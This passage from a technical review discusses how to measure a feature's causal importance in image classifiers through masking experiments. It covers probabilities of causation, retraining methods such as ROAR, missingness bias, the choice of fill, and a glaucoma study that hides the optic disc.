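where RR is the relative risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible, which corresponds to a PN above one half. Without monotonicity the formula still gives a lower bound, so the courts' rule is conservative. The dog features come nowhere near it, with ratios of 1.12 for the nose and mouth and 1.30 for the eyes.

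The recognition rates do not show that monotonicity is violated, although Du and colleagues write that they easily show it "is not met". Monotonicity means that no dog is missed with its nose visible but recognised with its nose covered. The network missed 16% of dogs with the nose visible and recognised 75% with it covered, and perhaps Du and colleagues took the fact that both figures are above zero as a violation. But the figures add up to 91%, so the two groups could be entirely separate dogs. They would have to overlap only if the figures added up to more than 100%, that is, if covering the nose raised the recognition rate. Covering the nose, eyes or mouth did not raise it.

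The mistake did not invalidate the scores. Because Du and colleagues rejected monotonicity, they reported ranges instead of single values, and these ranges are valid whether or not monotonicity holds.

### Counting the dogs

All this machinery deals with a missing piece of information, namely which dogs were recognised in which arm. In a paired design on one network, that information is sitting in the log of predictions. Researchers can fill in the four cells by counting, and then

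$$\text{PNS} = \frac{b}{n}, \qquad \text{PN} = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

Suppose the counts for the nose were $a = 424$, $b = 80$, $c = 26$ and $d = 70$. These numbers are invented, but they fit the published rates, since $424 + 80 = 504$ and $424 + 26 = 450$. The PNS is then $80/600 = 0.133$, the PN is $80/504 = 0.159$ and the PS is $80/150 = 0.533$. Monotonicity fails, because the network recognised 26 dogs only when their noses were masked.

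Two other networks with exactly the same recognition rates mark the ends of the range:

| Network | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest dogs lost | 450 | 54 | 0 | 96 | 0.107 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Invented example | 424 | 80 | 26 | 70 | 0.159 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Most dogs lost | 354 | 150 | 96 | 0 | 0.298 | 1 | 0.25 |

The network at the bottom behaves strangely. It recognises every dog in at least one of the two arms, but it recognises 96 of them only when the nose is hidden. The recognition rates don't rule out such a network, but the four counts would.

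If Du and colleagues used the same network for both arms of their trials, they already had the predictions needed for this count. The three scores would have been exact for those 600 dogs. Generalising to other dogs would still introduce sampling error, giving approximate 95% intervals in the invented example of 0.11 to 0.16 for the PNS, 0.13 to 0.19 for the PN and 0.45 to 0.61 for the PS. Unlike the bounds, these intervals shrink as the number of dogs grows. The PS interval is the widest because the PS is estimated from only 150 dogs.

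The count also shows whether monotonicity holds, since monotonicity fails for the tested network and cover if and only if $c$ is above zero. If the count were zero in 600 dogs, exceptions could still occur among other dogs, but a rate above about 0.5% would be unlikely.

There is good reason to expect exceptions. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* gives an example in which a network classified a photograph of a ladybug as "ladybug" from a small set of its pixels, with the rest masked. Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the classification to "adolescent newt", and revealing the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug". This breaks a stricter kind of monotonicity than the dog trials need, because it concerns any set of pixels and not just one feature of an otherwise complete image. It still suggests counting the exceptions where possible,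 rather than assuming that an image classifier is monotonic.

Researchers still need a sham mask when they use counts. If they use sham-masked photographs as the control arm, $b$ will be the number of dogs that the network recognised with the sham mask but missed with the nose covered.

### What "sufficient" can mean

PS describes how the classifier responds when a masked feature is unmasked, so it is as much about recognition as PN is. Du and colleagues say that PN-FI measures a feature's importance for recognising images and PS-FI its importance for generating them, but their experiment generated no images. Measuring a nose's importance for generation would take a model that produces images and a way to score them.

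They also write that if PS is 1, the feature is "the only reason" for the outcome, which can't be right either. The network recognised 75% of dogs without seeing their noses, yet the nose's PS could be 1 according to their own table. The PS of the eyes and of the mouth could also be 1, and the three features cannot all be the only reason.

Even without these slips, "sufficient" would be confusing, because researchers use it for different things. To test sufficiency in Pearl's sense, a researcher restores a missing feature to an otherwise intact image. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, apply this sense to loan decisions. In their example, the purpose of one rejected applicant's loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, which means the algorithm would have approved her with 28% probability if she had wanted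 the money for furniture and her circumstances were otherwise the same. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) likewise starts from a case where both the cause and the outcome are absent, and restores the cause.

The other common meaning is that part of the image is enough by itself. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, a set of pixels is sufficient if the network still gives the original label when everything else is masked, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. A set is necessary if masking only those pixels changes the label, and masking any smaller part of the set would not. A complete set is enough by itself to give the original label, and masking it changes the label.

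The two senses of "necessary" are close. If we ignore the requirement that the set be as small as possible, PN is the share of recognised dogs for which the nose is necessary in this pixel sense. The two senses of "sufficient", however, can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, one network might output "dog" if it detects a nose or eyes, and another only if it detects both.

| Rule for "dog" | Cover the nose, keep the eyes | Show only the nose |
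|---|---|---|
| Nose or eyes | Still "dog" | "Dog" |
| Nose and eyes | Not "dog" | Not "dog" |

The network that needs both the nose and the eyes always misses the dog when the nose is covered and always recognises it again when the nose is uncovered. The nose's PS is therefore 1, although a nose by itself is not enough for recognition. For the network that needs either feature, a nose by itself is enough, but its PNS is 0 because the network still recognises the dog by its eyes when the nose is hidden. Its PS is undefined because there are no missed dogs to restore. Du and colleagues' experiment gives some information about the middle column but none about the last one.

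A set of pixels can also be sufficient for a label while giving it little confidence. In one photograph of a washbasin, a network gave the right label with a confidence of 0.6. A small sufficient set of pixels also produced "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, which was still higher than for any other label. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, the tool that found these sets needed about 4% of the image on average to keep the label. Sets that were also necessary and matched the original confidence took about 53%. The choice of fill matters more here than in the dog trials, because fill covers nearly all of the picture. If a fully masked image already gets the label, the empty set counts as sufficient. A stricter definition requires the label to stay the same under every masking in a collection.

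Other researchers measure something similar by varying the rest of the input instead of blanking it out. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), a feature value is sufficient to the extent that changes to all the other features do not flip the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the average prediction within a chosen distance of the original.

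A third pair of definitions treats the feature as a diagnostic test for the model's output. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines sufficiency as the share of cases with the feature that get the label, which corresponds to the test's precision. It defines necessity as the share of cases with the label that have the feature, which corresponds to recall. Pooling the two arms of the nose trial gives 1,200 photographs, half of them with a visible nose. Sufficiency is then $504/600 = 0.84$ and necessity is $504/(504 + 450) = 0.53$.

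That necessity score is well above 0.298, the highest value Pearl's PN could take, and it would be 0.5 even if the network ignored noses completely. It also changes with the mix of photographs in the pool. Watson and colleagues point out that Pearl's framework has no counterpart to the score. They can recover Pearl's PN and PS from their own definition of sufficiency by choosing a special set of cases, and they regard the greater flexibility as an advantage. The flexibility seems less useful for a masking experiment, where researchers want to know what the mask changed. Their search for important combinations of features also needs a short list of candidates, so for images someone must first group the pixels into meaningful parts. Nose, eyes and mouth would be enough, with only eight combinations to consider.

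Anyone reporting that a feature is "sufficient" should therefore say what happened to the rest of the image.

### When bounds are still needed

Counting requires the same network's predictions for each image with and without the mask. Anyone who has only the published rates, as readers of the dog study do, must rely on Tian and Pearl's bounds. The same applies to anyone who masked a random half of the test images and left the other half unmasked.

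Bounds are also needed when the question is about the world outside the program. Galhotra and colleagues could run a loan algorithm as often as they liked, but they wanted to know how its decision would change if an applicant's actual circumstances changed, not just an entry on the form. An applicant with a different job might also have different savings, and nobody knows exactly how one would affect the other. They therefore derive bounds that require only a causal diagram. They also derive exact values for algorithms in which improving an attribute never turns an approval into a refusal. Masking part of an image leaves every other pixel unchanged, so this uncertainty doesn't arise.

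Researchers can still measure the PNS directly with random fills if the network is frozen, because its prediction for the uncovered dog is fixed. They can cover each dog's nose with many random fills and record the share of fills for which the network fails to recognise the dog. The PNS is the average of these shares over all the test dogs, with the share set to zero for any dog that the network fails to recognise with its nose uncovered.

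The PNS is harder to determine when networks are retrained. Suppose that 90% of networks trained on visible noses recognise a certain dog, and that 60% of networks trained and tested on covered noses also recognise it. The PNS for this dog depends on how we pair networks from the two groups, and no pairing is uniquely correct. Pairing networks that share a random seed is only a convention. Without a pairing, the Fréchet bounds place the PNS between 0.30 and 0.40.

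Watson and Beckers study outcomes that stay random even when every cause is known. They treat the two potential outcomes as independent once those causes are fixed, which would give this dog a PNS of $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. They prove that when some causes remain unobserved, allowing for this randomness does not by itself change the bounds. However, it makes room for new assumptions that can narrow them. One of these, called a margin, is that no case is certain to turn out either way.

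If the nose rates came from many retrained networks rather than one, and every dog had between a 5% and a 95% chance of being recognised in each arm, the range for PNS would shrink from 0.09–0.25 to about 0.13–0.23. Those limits look doubtful for photographs, since nearly every network will probably recognise an easy dog. Researchers who have trained the networks can check them, and could then calculate bounds for each dog and average them.

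### Features and labels with more than two values

So far the nose has been either visible or covered, and the network's answer has been either "dog" or something else. Real experiments often have more than two treatments or outcomes. The corrected protocol for the dogs includes a sham arm, and the network may distinguish among eleven kinds of animal.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) derives bounds on probabilities of causation for treatments and outcomes with any number of values. In its medical example, a randomised trial of three treatments, 77% of patients do well on Treatment 1, 90% do poorly on Treatment 2 and 74% have a moderate result on Treatment 3. The trial data alone put the share of patients who would respond in all three ways between 0.41 and 0.74. Adding records of patients who chose their own treatment narrows the range to 0.509–0.588,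 so this group is a majority. An earlier method gave 0.428–0.588, which includes values below one half.

Shu and colleagues proved that their bounds are valid and checked by computer that they are sharp for variables with three or four values. They could only conjecture that the bounds are sharp in general, because the usual linear programming check needs $n^n \cdot n$ variables for $n$ treatments and $n$ outcomes, which is 81 for $n = 3$ and about 3 trillion for $n = 11$. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, then proved that the main bounds are sharp for any number of values, and gave a single formula that also covers the remaining cases.

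These results would help a masking experiment less than they help in the medical example. The extra records were useful in that example because patients' choices were related to how they would respond. Shu and Li note that such records add nothing if treatment is assigned independently of the response, as it is when researchers place the masks themselves.

The more useful contribution is a precise name for quantities that involve several arms at once. For the dogs, the most informative of these is the share that the network recognises when intact, still recognises with a sham, and misses with the nose covered. Suppose the network recognises 84% of dogs when intact, 80% with a sham and 75% with the nose covered. From these rates alone, the share could be anything between 0 and 25%. With all three predictions for each dog, we can again count the dogs that fit this pattern.

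## Removing pixels, with and without retraining

When researchers cover a dog's nose in an image, recognition drops both because the nose is missing and because the covered image is unlike the training images. A sham mask is one way to separate the two effects. The other common remedy is retraining, or fitting a new network on masked images so that the masked test images resemble its training data.

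Most of the evidence on retraining comes from research on importance maps, such as the saliency maps that Yang and colleagues criticised. These maps rank the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a prediction. To test a map, researchers remove its highest-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy falls, so they face the same problem as anyone who masks a feature such as a dog's nose.

### Remove and Retrain

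*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the problem can be. It used ResNet-50, a standard network that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour reduced accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53% on equally damaged test photographs. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for this accuracy, but the original network could use almost none of it. Someone who tested only the original network might have attributed the whole 76-point drop to missing information, which explains at most about 13 points.

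They named their procedure ROAR, for Remove and Retrain. It has four steps.

1. Train a network on intact images and use an importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each version, train a new network from random weights on the modified training images and measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Do this five times.
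4. Repeat the process with a random ranking and with one from a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

A useful importance method should find pixels whose removal lowers accuracy more than random removal does. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods, counting variants, on three collections of photographs. Three standard gradient-based methods did no better than random removal and usually did worse, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

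### What a retrained network can show

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends only on whether a random number $z$ is positive. Feature number $j$ has the value

$$x_j = d_j\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_j z + \epsilon).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random noise, while $a_j$ and $d_j$ stay the same in every example. Only the first four features have a non-zero $a_j$, so only those four depend on $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

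ROAR correctly found which features contain information about the label. The original model's drop was also real. All 16 features contain multiples of the same noise $\eta$, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. Without those 12, the original model can no longer remove the noise, so it fails.

An invented example with three pixels makes this easier to see. Let $\eta$ be the lighting, which varies from photograph to photograph around an average of zero, and let

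$$p_1 = \eta + 0.1z, \qquad p_2 = \eta + 0.2z, \qquad p_3 = \eta.$$

The third pixel shows a blank wall and contains no information about $z$ on its own. A model that computes $p_2 - p_3 = 0.2z$ always gets the label right. If we replace the third pixel with its average value of zero, the same model computes $\eta + 0.2z$, which has the right sign only about 56% of the time when $\eta$ and $z$ are standard normal. A new model trained on the remaining pixels can compute $p_2 - p_1 = 0.1z$ and always get the label right, so the task doesn't require the third pixel, even though the original model depended heavily on it.

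A small drop after retraining therefore does not show that the original network ignored the feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, and that if the same information appears in several places, accuracy may not fall until all the copies are removed. To address this redundancy, they removed pixels at several levels and looked for a sudden fall in accuracy. An experiment that masks a single feature, such as the nose, has no series of levels to compare. This is a good reason to test both the original model and a retrained one, as researchers have done with glaucoma detectors.

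A large drop is more informative. Suppose the original network recognises 84% of dogs with their noses visible, and no network can learn to recognise more than 70% without them, at the same rate of errors on other animals. The original must then be getting something from the nose's pixels, because if it ignored them, its 84% would be achievable without them. (This assumes that training works as well on masked images as on intact ones. A clumsy fill could make learning harder in itself.)

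### Black patches and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at how a network responds to masks that were not in its training data. They used the term "missingness bias" for the distortion caused by whatever replaces the missing pixels.

Researchers compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image, so it needs a value at every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so researchers can delete a patch without replacing it.

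Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, in random order, most salient first or least salient first. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. With a random half of the patches removed, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost information. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little connection in meaning with the old ones.

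Jain and colleagues then trained new versions of both networks with half of the patches removed at random. This made ResNet-50 much more stable but hardly changed the transformer. They concluded that convolutional networks need retraining and transformers don't. This is an advantage of transformers, because researchers can experiment on the original network instead of a surrogate trained substantially differently.

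However, the main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens gave a further improvement. So part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. A masking experiment also should not always find stable predictions, since a prediction ought to change if the hidden feature matters.

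This ambiguity affects their test in which they removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks' labels for other objects changed. The labels changed more for a ResNet-50, where black patches covered the people, than for a transformer, where the tokens showing them were deleted. Some of those changes could be bias, but a network might also have learned to treat a person as evidence for a skateboard.

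The clearest practical damage was to LIME, a popular tool that hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked as most important with different colours agreed barely more than random choices would. Removing these regions also changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. After retraining, LIME's explanations for ResNet-50 did better than random ones.

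### Correcting the outputs

A much cheaper repair leaves the network as it is and adjusts its scores. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a network gives each label on masked and on intact images:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{label frequencies, masked} \,\|\, \text{label frequencies, intact}\big).$$

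The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. Sridhar and colleagues freeze the network and pass its raw scores $z$ through one extra layer, $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the network's answer for the intact one. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often left less bias than retraining, and it often beat modified transformers that skip the masked patches.

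*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses token deletion to look for shortcuts and claims that deleting tokens causes no missingness bias. The last result above casts doubt on that claim. Deletion seems to reduce the bias without always removing it.

The measure counts every change in the label frequencies as bias, even when the change is correct. If masks hide some of the tumours in a set of brain scans, a good classifier should predict "healthy" more often. Sridhar and colleagues found that the excess of "healthy" predictions persisted when they avoided masking the central patches most likely to contain the tumour, so some of it was probably real bias. But a correction designed to restore the original prediction could also hide part of the effect that a masking experiment is meant to measure. It would be safer to fit the correction only on masks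 that leave the feature of interest visible.

### Masking every layer

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a method meant to give convolutional networks something like a transformer's ability to skip a region. An ordinary mask changes only the input, so every layer processes the grey or black area as part of the picture. Layer masking carries the mask through the network without changing any weights. Before each layer, it blanks the hidden region and fills a thin strip along the boundary with averages of the visible neighbours, so that filters crossing the boundary do not respond to a sharp edge. After each layer, it resizes the mask to match the layer's output. The final averaging step counts only the visible positions.

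They ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet with more and more 16-by-16 patches hidden. These are its accuracies averaged over all levels of masking, from nothing hidden to everything hidden:

| Method | Random patches first | Most salient patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When patches were hidden with black or grey, hiding random ones did more damage than hiding the most salient ones. If the damage came from lost information, the opposite would be expected. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while salient patches tend to form a solid block. With layer masking, hiding the most salient patches did more damage, as expected, and accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half of the patches hidden. However, the network was not trained with layer masking, so the method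 may have side effects of its own.

### When the outline reveals the object

A mask that fits an object exactly has the object's outline. A grey patch shaped like sunglasses still suggests sunglasses, even though it hides every pixel of them.

Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore split the effect of a mask into the loss of the hidden content, the colour of the fill and the shape of the mask. To isolate the effect of shape, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and masked the main object in each. They then cut the same mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the image. The broken mask has the same area and colour as the original, but no recognisable outline.

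The broken mask usually leaves part of the object visible, so accuracy should be higher with it than with the object mask, whether or not the network uses shape. We therefore need to compare the gap in accuracy across masking methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer masking gives 60% accuracy with broken masks and 30% with object masks, while grey gives 55% and 40%. The gaps are 30 and 15 points. Both methods hide the same content, so the smaller gap with grey suggests that the outline helped the network more when the mask was grey. This inference holds only if grey is equally disruptive in both positions.

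In the real experiment, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with object masks and the highest with broken ones, which fits a lower reliance on shape. With black and grey masks, the network could still often identify sunglasses and obelisks from the mask alone. It probably helped that sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. A researcher would then underestimate how much the network relies on the object itself. The error can also go the other way. With a black mask over a prairie grouse, the network often answered "black grouse", so the fill had added false evidence as well as removing true evidence. (Enlarging a mask so that it fits the object less closely is another way to test for help from the outline, which researchers have used on chest X-rays.)

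Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training included random grey patches. It handled grey masks well, but for some classes, such as sunglasses, it still seemed to use the mask's shape.

### Retraining can teach the network to read the mask

Retraining on masks that follow the object can make the problem worse, because the new network can learn to predict the class from the outline. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues warned in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that a choice of pixels can encode the prediction it is supposed to explain. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues tested how much class information the masks in ROAR contain by training a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with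 85% for a network trained on full images.

In their simplest example, the label is the side an object is on, left or right. If the mask always covers the object, a retrained network can get every label right from the mask's position. ROAR would then give a perfect importance map a very poor score.

The general argument uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. Then

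$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can use. The right side is the information in the image once the mask is known, plus the information in the mask, minus any of the mask's information that the image does not reveal. When a solid colour fills the masked pixels, the mask is visible, so nothing is subtracted and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards accuracy.

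Rong and colleagues therefore looked for a fill that is hard to spot. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and added a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved for all the missing values together.

With this fill, retraining mattered much less. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between the rankings of importance methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. They proposed skipping retraining, which cut the computing time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The result is strong evidence that retraining can be skipped when ranking importance methods, which was their purpose. The evidence is weaker for an experiment on one feature, where the size of the drop matters, because two procedures can agree on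 a ranking and still give very different effects.

Another solution is to retrain with randomly chosen masks, so that the masks have no connection with the class. Jethani and colleagues train their evaluating network this way. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the original network on images with random parts missing, and they never remove more than a fixed share of each image in training or testing. If the limit is 10% of the image and the supposedly important region covers 30%, they remove a random third of the region each time and average the results.

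They tested the idea on explanations they had made steadily worse by adding random changes, so they knew the correct order. Their method recovered that order better than earlier methods did. Another advantage for feature experiments is that the same adapted network can classify each test image with and without the feature, which keeps the design paired.

### The arrangement of the missing pixels

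Recent work suggests that even random masks need careful matching. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) retrained networks on bird photographs that were missing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle.

| Share of image missing | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

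This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar, so the pixels left around scattered gaps still contain most of the removed information. A sham mask should therefore match the real one in arrangement as well as area, so scattered grey pixels would be a poor control for a solid cover over a dog's nose.

The same effect biases ROAR in favour of blurry importance maps, which remove pixels in larger clumps. Song and colleagues blurred maps with two simple filters, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. Rong and colleagues' method of filling in removed pixels did not prevent this, as scores on their version of the test improved in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

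Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all, because a pixel keeps all its information until it is removed, so accuracy may not change until the last relevant pixel is gone. They instead shift the whole image gradually away from the feature and use a generative model to keep it realistic. This may be a better way to compare importance maps, but it is less suited to measuring the effect of a particular feature, such as a nose, because the change is no longer confined to a region the researcher chose.

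### What the fill contributes

For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the role of the fill is easy to calculate. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $g_i$ changes the output by

$$w_i(g_i - x_i).$$

If masking sets a pixel to zero and zero is black, masking a pixel that is already black has no effect, however large its weight. Filling with the average colour likewise has no effect on a pixel that already has that colour. The result always depends on the contrast between the feature and its replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the fill defines what counts as the feature's absence, and that black pixels are themselves features.

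In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared 11 ways to fill in removed pixels, including plain colours, noise and shuffled pixels. When they removed important pixels from ImageNet photographs without retraining the classifier, the ranking of importance methods depended on the fill. They proved that this happens even with linear models, where a black fill and added noise favour different methods.

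Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the image familiar to the network. None of the existing fills did both well, and those that removed information more efficiently also made the images less familiar. An image made entirely of fill should not favour any class, but with most of the fills the network predicted one with high confidence. They therefore compute a special fill for each network, an image designed to bring the values entering its last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise than the other fills. In a masking experiment, however, comparing two networks would also mean comparing two treatments, because each network needs its own fill.

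More natural-looking fills also have problems. Jain and colleagues found that average and random colours caused much the same bias as black. Blurring caused less, but they could still roughly make out the objects in fully blurred photographs. Generated content can put the feature back, since a program that fills in a dog's face may well draw another snout. It can even add evidence, as in Picard and colleagues' example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A generator would paint more snow whether it was replacing the snow or the dog.

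Researchers still use simple fills without retraining. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests its importance maps by replacing up to 90% of the pixels with the average colour and also reports results with Rong and colleagues' fill. Using more than one fill at least shows whether a conclusion depends on which fill is used.

### What each design estimates

| Design | What the drop in accuracy estimates | Likely source of error |
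|---|---|---|
| Original network, plain colour | Effect of replacing the feature with that colour | Strange fill, revealing outline |
| Original network, blur | Effect of losing fine detail | Feature still partly visible |
| Original network, average of neighbouring pixels | Effect of blending the feature into its surroundings | Poor imitation over large areas |
| Original network, generated content | Effect of replacing the feature with something plausible | Generator restores the feature or adds evidence |
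| Original network, deleted tokens or layer masking | Effect of leaving the region out of the calculation | Network did not run this way in training |
| Network adapted to random masks | Effect of masking on a network used to masks | Adapted network may rely on other features |
| New networks, feature masked in training and testing | Cost of learning the task without the feature | Redundant features, class information in the mask |

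For the dogs, it would be sensible to test the original network and a copy adapted to random solid covers on the same images, with a sham for every cover. The random covers should appear equally often on dogs and on other animals. If covering the nose has a similar effect on both networks after subtracting the sham's effect, the strangeness of the cover probably doesn't explain the effect. A much smaller effect in the adapted copy would be harder to interpret, because the original drop might have come mostly from the unfamiliar cover, but training with covers might also have taught the copy to rely less on noses.

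## Hiding the optic disc from a glaucoma detector

In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) masked the same region of eye photographs both with and without retraining the model. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. Doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, the round spot at the back of the eye where the nerve begins. The disc has a hollow in its centre called the cup. The cup-to-disc ratio, which is the cup's height divided by the disc's height, rises as nerve tissue around the cup dies.

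Hemelings and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma and to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio. They wanted to know how well a network could do either task with the optic disc hidden.

### Splitting by patient

The photographs came from a glaucoma clinic at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The detection task used 13,551 photographs of 7,009 eyes from 3,592 patients, just over half of whom had glaucoma. Hemelings and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the patients to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, and kept all of a patient's photographs in the same split. They divided the 23,930 photographs for the ratio task in the same way.

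Splitting the data by image would have leaked information from the training split into the test split. The clinic usually photographed both eyes and took a stereo pair of each, so a typical patient has four images. If each image had a 70% chance of going into the training split, the chance that at least one of the other three images of a test image's patient was there would be $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. A network could then recognise an eye by its blood vessels and repeat the label it had learned for that patient. Hiding the disc would not prevent this, because the vessels extend far beyond it, so the leak would look like evidence of glaucoma outside the disc.

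Doctors at the clinic diagnosed glaucoma using eye pressure, visual field tests and other examinations, so the labels did not come from the photographs alone. They estimated the cup-to-disc ratio to the nearest 0.05 while examining the patient.

### The two families of masks

One set of masks put a black circle over the disc, with a diameter of 10% to 60% of the image's width. The other set blacked out everything except a circle around the disc's centre, in one case leaving only 1% of the width visible. The average disc takes up 23% of the image's height, so a 20% circle covers most of a typical disc and a 30% circle covers all of it. A 60% circle also hides a wide area around the disc and takes up about 28% of the square image.

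At each step, every photograph got a circle of the same size. A mask fitted to each disc would have shown a retrained network how large the disc was, which is the outline problem again. Small circles leave the edges of large discs visible, but the largest circles extend well past them.

Hemelings and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks for every mask. They trained 64 networks in total, covering 16 settings per task, with three runs per setting for glaucoma and one for the ratio. They also took the networks trained on intact photographs and tested them on photographs with the disc covered.

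### What the networks could still predict

The results for the ratio are values of explained variance, $R^2$, which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always guessing the average.

| Task | Intact images | 60% circle, retrained | 60% circle, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, Leuven (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.87 or 0.88 | Within 0.03 of retrained |
| Glaucoma, external test (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.80 | Not reported |
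| Cup-to-disc ratio, Leuven ($R^2$) | 77% | 37% | 17% |

With retraining, the AUC for glaucoma was still 0.92 when the circle covered 20% of the width. It fell to 0.88 at 30%, where the circle passes the edge of the disc, and then hardly changed up to 60%. The ratio estimates also worsened most between 20% and 30%, but they kept getting worse as the circle grew.

For glaucoma at 60%, Hemelings and colleagues give 0.88 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.90) in their abstract and 0.87 (0.85 to 0.88) in their results. Both figures also appear without explanation in their preprint, *Glaucoma detection beyond the optic disc* (2021), and the *Author Correction* (2023) does not address them. The discrepancy may be a copying error, since the interval for the ratio on intact images also differs slightly between the abstract and the results. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

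The external test used REFUGE, a public collection of 1,200 photographs, 120 of eyes with glaucoma. Covering the disc lowered the AUC by 0.07, about as much as in Leuven. This makes it unlikely that the masked networks relied only on a quirk of the Leuven clinic's images. However, *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUC of only 0.58 without the disc on a different collection.

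The result for the ratio is perhaps more surprising. The ratio measures the disc itself, yet a network given only images with the disc hidden still explained 37% of the ratio's variation.

### A larger circle that did less damage

Without retraining, the network's $R^2$ for the ratio was zero with the 20% circle but 17% with the 60% circle. The larger circle hides everything the smaller one does and much more, so lost information can't explain why the smaller one lowered $R^2$ further. Hemelings and colleagues suggest that the 20% circle had such a large effect because it obscured the disc's border, but the 60% circle obscures the border too.

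A likelier explanation is that the network misread the small circle. In a typical eye, a 20% circle leaves a thin ring of disc tissue around a dark centre, which may resemble the thin rim around a very large cup. (A real cup is pale, so the resemblance is far from perfect.)

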